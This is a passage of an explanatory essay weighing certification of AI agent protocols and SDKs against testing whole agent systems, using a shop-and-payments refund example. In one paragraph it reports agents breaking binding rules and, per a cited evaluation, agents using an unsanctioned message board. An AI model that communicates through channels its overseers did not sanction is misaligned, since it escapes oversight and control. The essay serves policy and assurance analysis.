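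Two features of Bluetooth certification would be hard to copy for AI agents. Bluetooth's trade association can enforce certification because manufacturers need the trademark, while a company can put an agent online without asking anyone. Bluetooth's profiles also cover narrow sets of actions, such as answering and ending a call from a headset, so testers can specify exactly what each signal should do. An agent that reads prose has no such fixed set of actions, and even a headset's certificate doesn't cover what the caller says.

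Certificate duration is a larger problem for agents. Eight months passed between MCP's November 2025 version and the one that removed sessions. SDKs adopt new versions on their own schedules, so Model Context Protocol advises developers to check each SDK's documentation. A three-year certificate could outlast several versions of the protocol. Tying it to specific versions of the specification, software and tests would be more useful. MCP's tiers partly do this, since assessments use a fixed release of the test suite, and new tests count only once an assessment adopts a newer release.

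Who runs the test also matters, especially when the result is a failure rate. If a company's agents fail in 1% of runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 4.9% chance of showing no failures. If the company repeats the test 20 times and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published result shows no failures rises to about 63%. An independent tester could prevent this, as could a rule requiring the company to announce each test in advance and publish every result.

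Standards bodies have mostly worked on other parts of the problem. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, already allows independent auditors to certify an organisation's procedures for managing its AI systems, but a payments company could hold that certificate and still run an agent that misreads the shop's approvals.

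### Protocols or whole systems

One argument for certifying protocols and their implementations is that the test results can be reused. Thousands of developers can rely on one tested SDK, and the result doesn't depend on which model they connect to it. Conformance tests are also easy to repeat. A shop can ask its payments company for a test report without seeing that company's model or instructions. When a refund goes wrong, the report helps the two companies rule out causes such as a server that mishandles cancelled tasks.

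Critics can reply that whole systems harm customers, and that a certificate for one layer may wrongly reassure people about the others. The experiments on message formats support this worry, since JSON handoffs did little to stop agents from breaking binding rules. Certifying the parts separately also misses composition failures, such as those that model checking found between pairs of protocols. A protocol certificate also would not cover a channel that agents find for themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had used an unsanctioned message board.

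Testing whole systems would catch more of these failures, but each result applies only to one combination of models, instructions and tools, and replacing any of them may invalidate it. In the refund example, the system also belongs to two companies, so a tester would need access to both, and the payments company would have to repeat the test with every shop it serves.

The dispute over certification depends largely on how many failures come from breaches of the protocol's own rules. If most did, certified SDKs would prevent most of them. The available evidence suggests that many of the failures that hurt customers come instead from missing constraints, misread approvals and unassigned duties, though no study has counted them across real deployments. That favours narrow certificates for implementations that name the version and the tests, and separate tests of the complete system wherever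 an agent can move money or do something else that is hard to reverse.

For the shop, this would mean choosing an SDK that passes the tests for the features it uses, asking the payments company for its A2A test results, and running its own set of difficult refunds through both companies' agents. It would have to rerun the refunds whenever either company changed its model. A payments company that serves thousands of shops may refuse to take part each time. If so, the shop can still limit what its agent may request without a person's signature.
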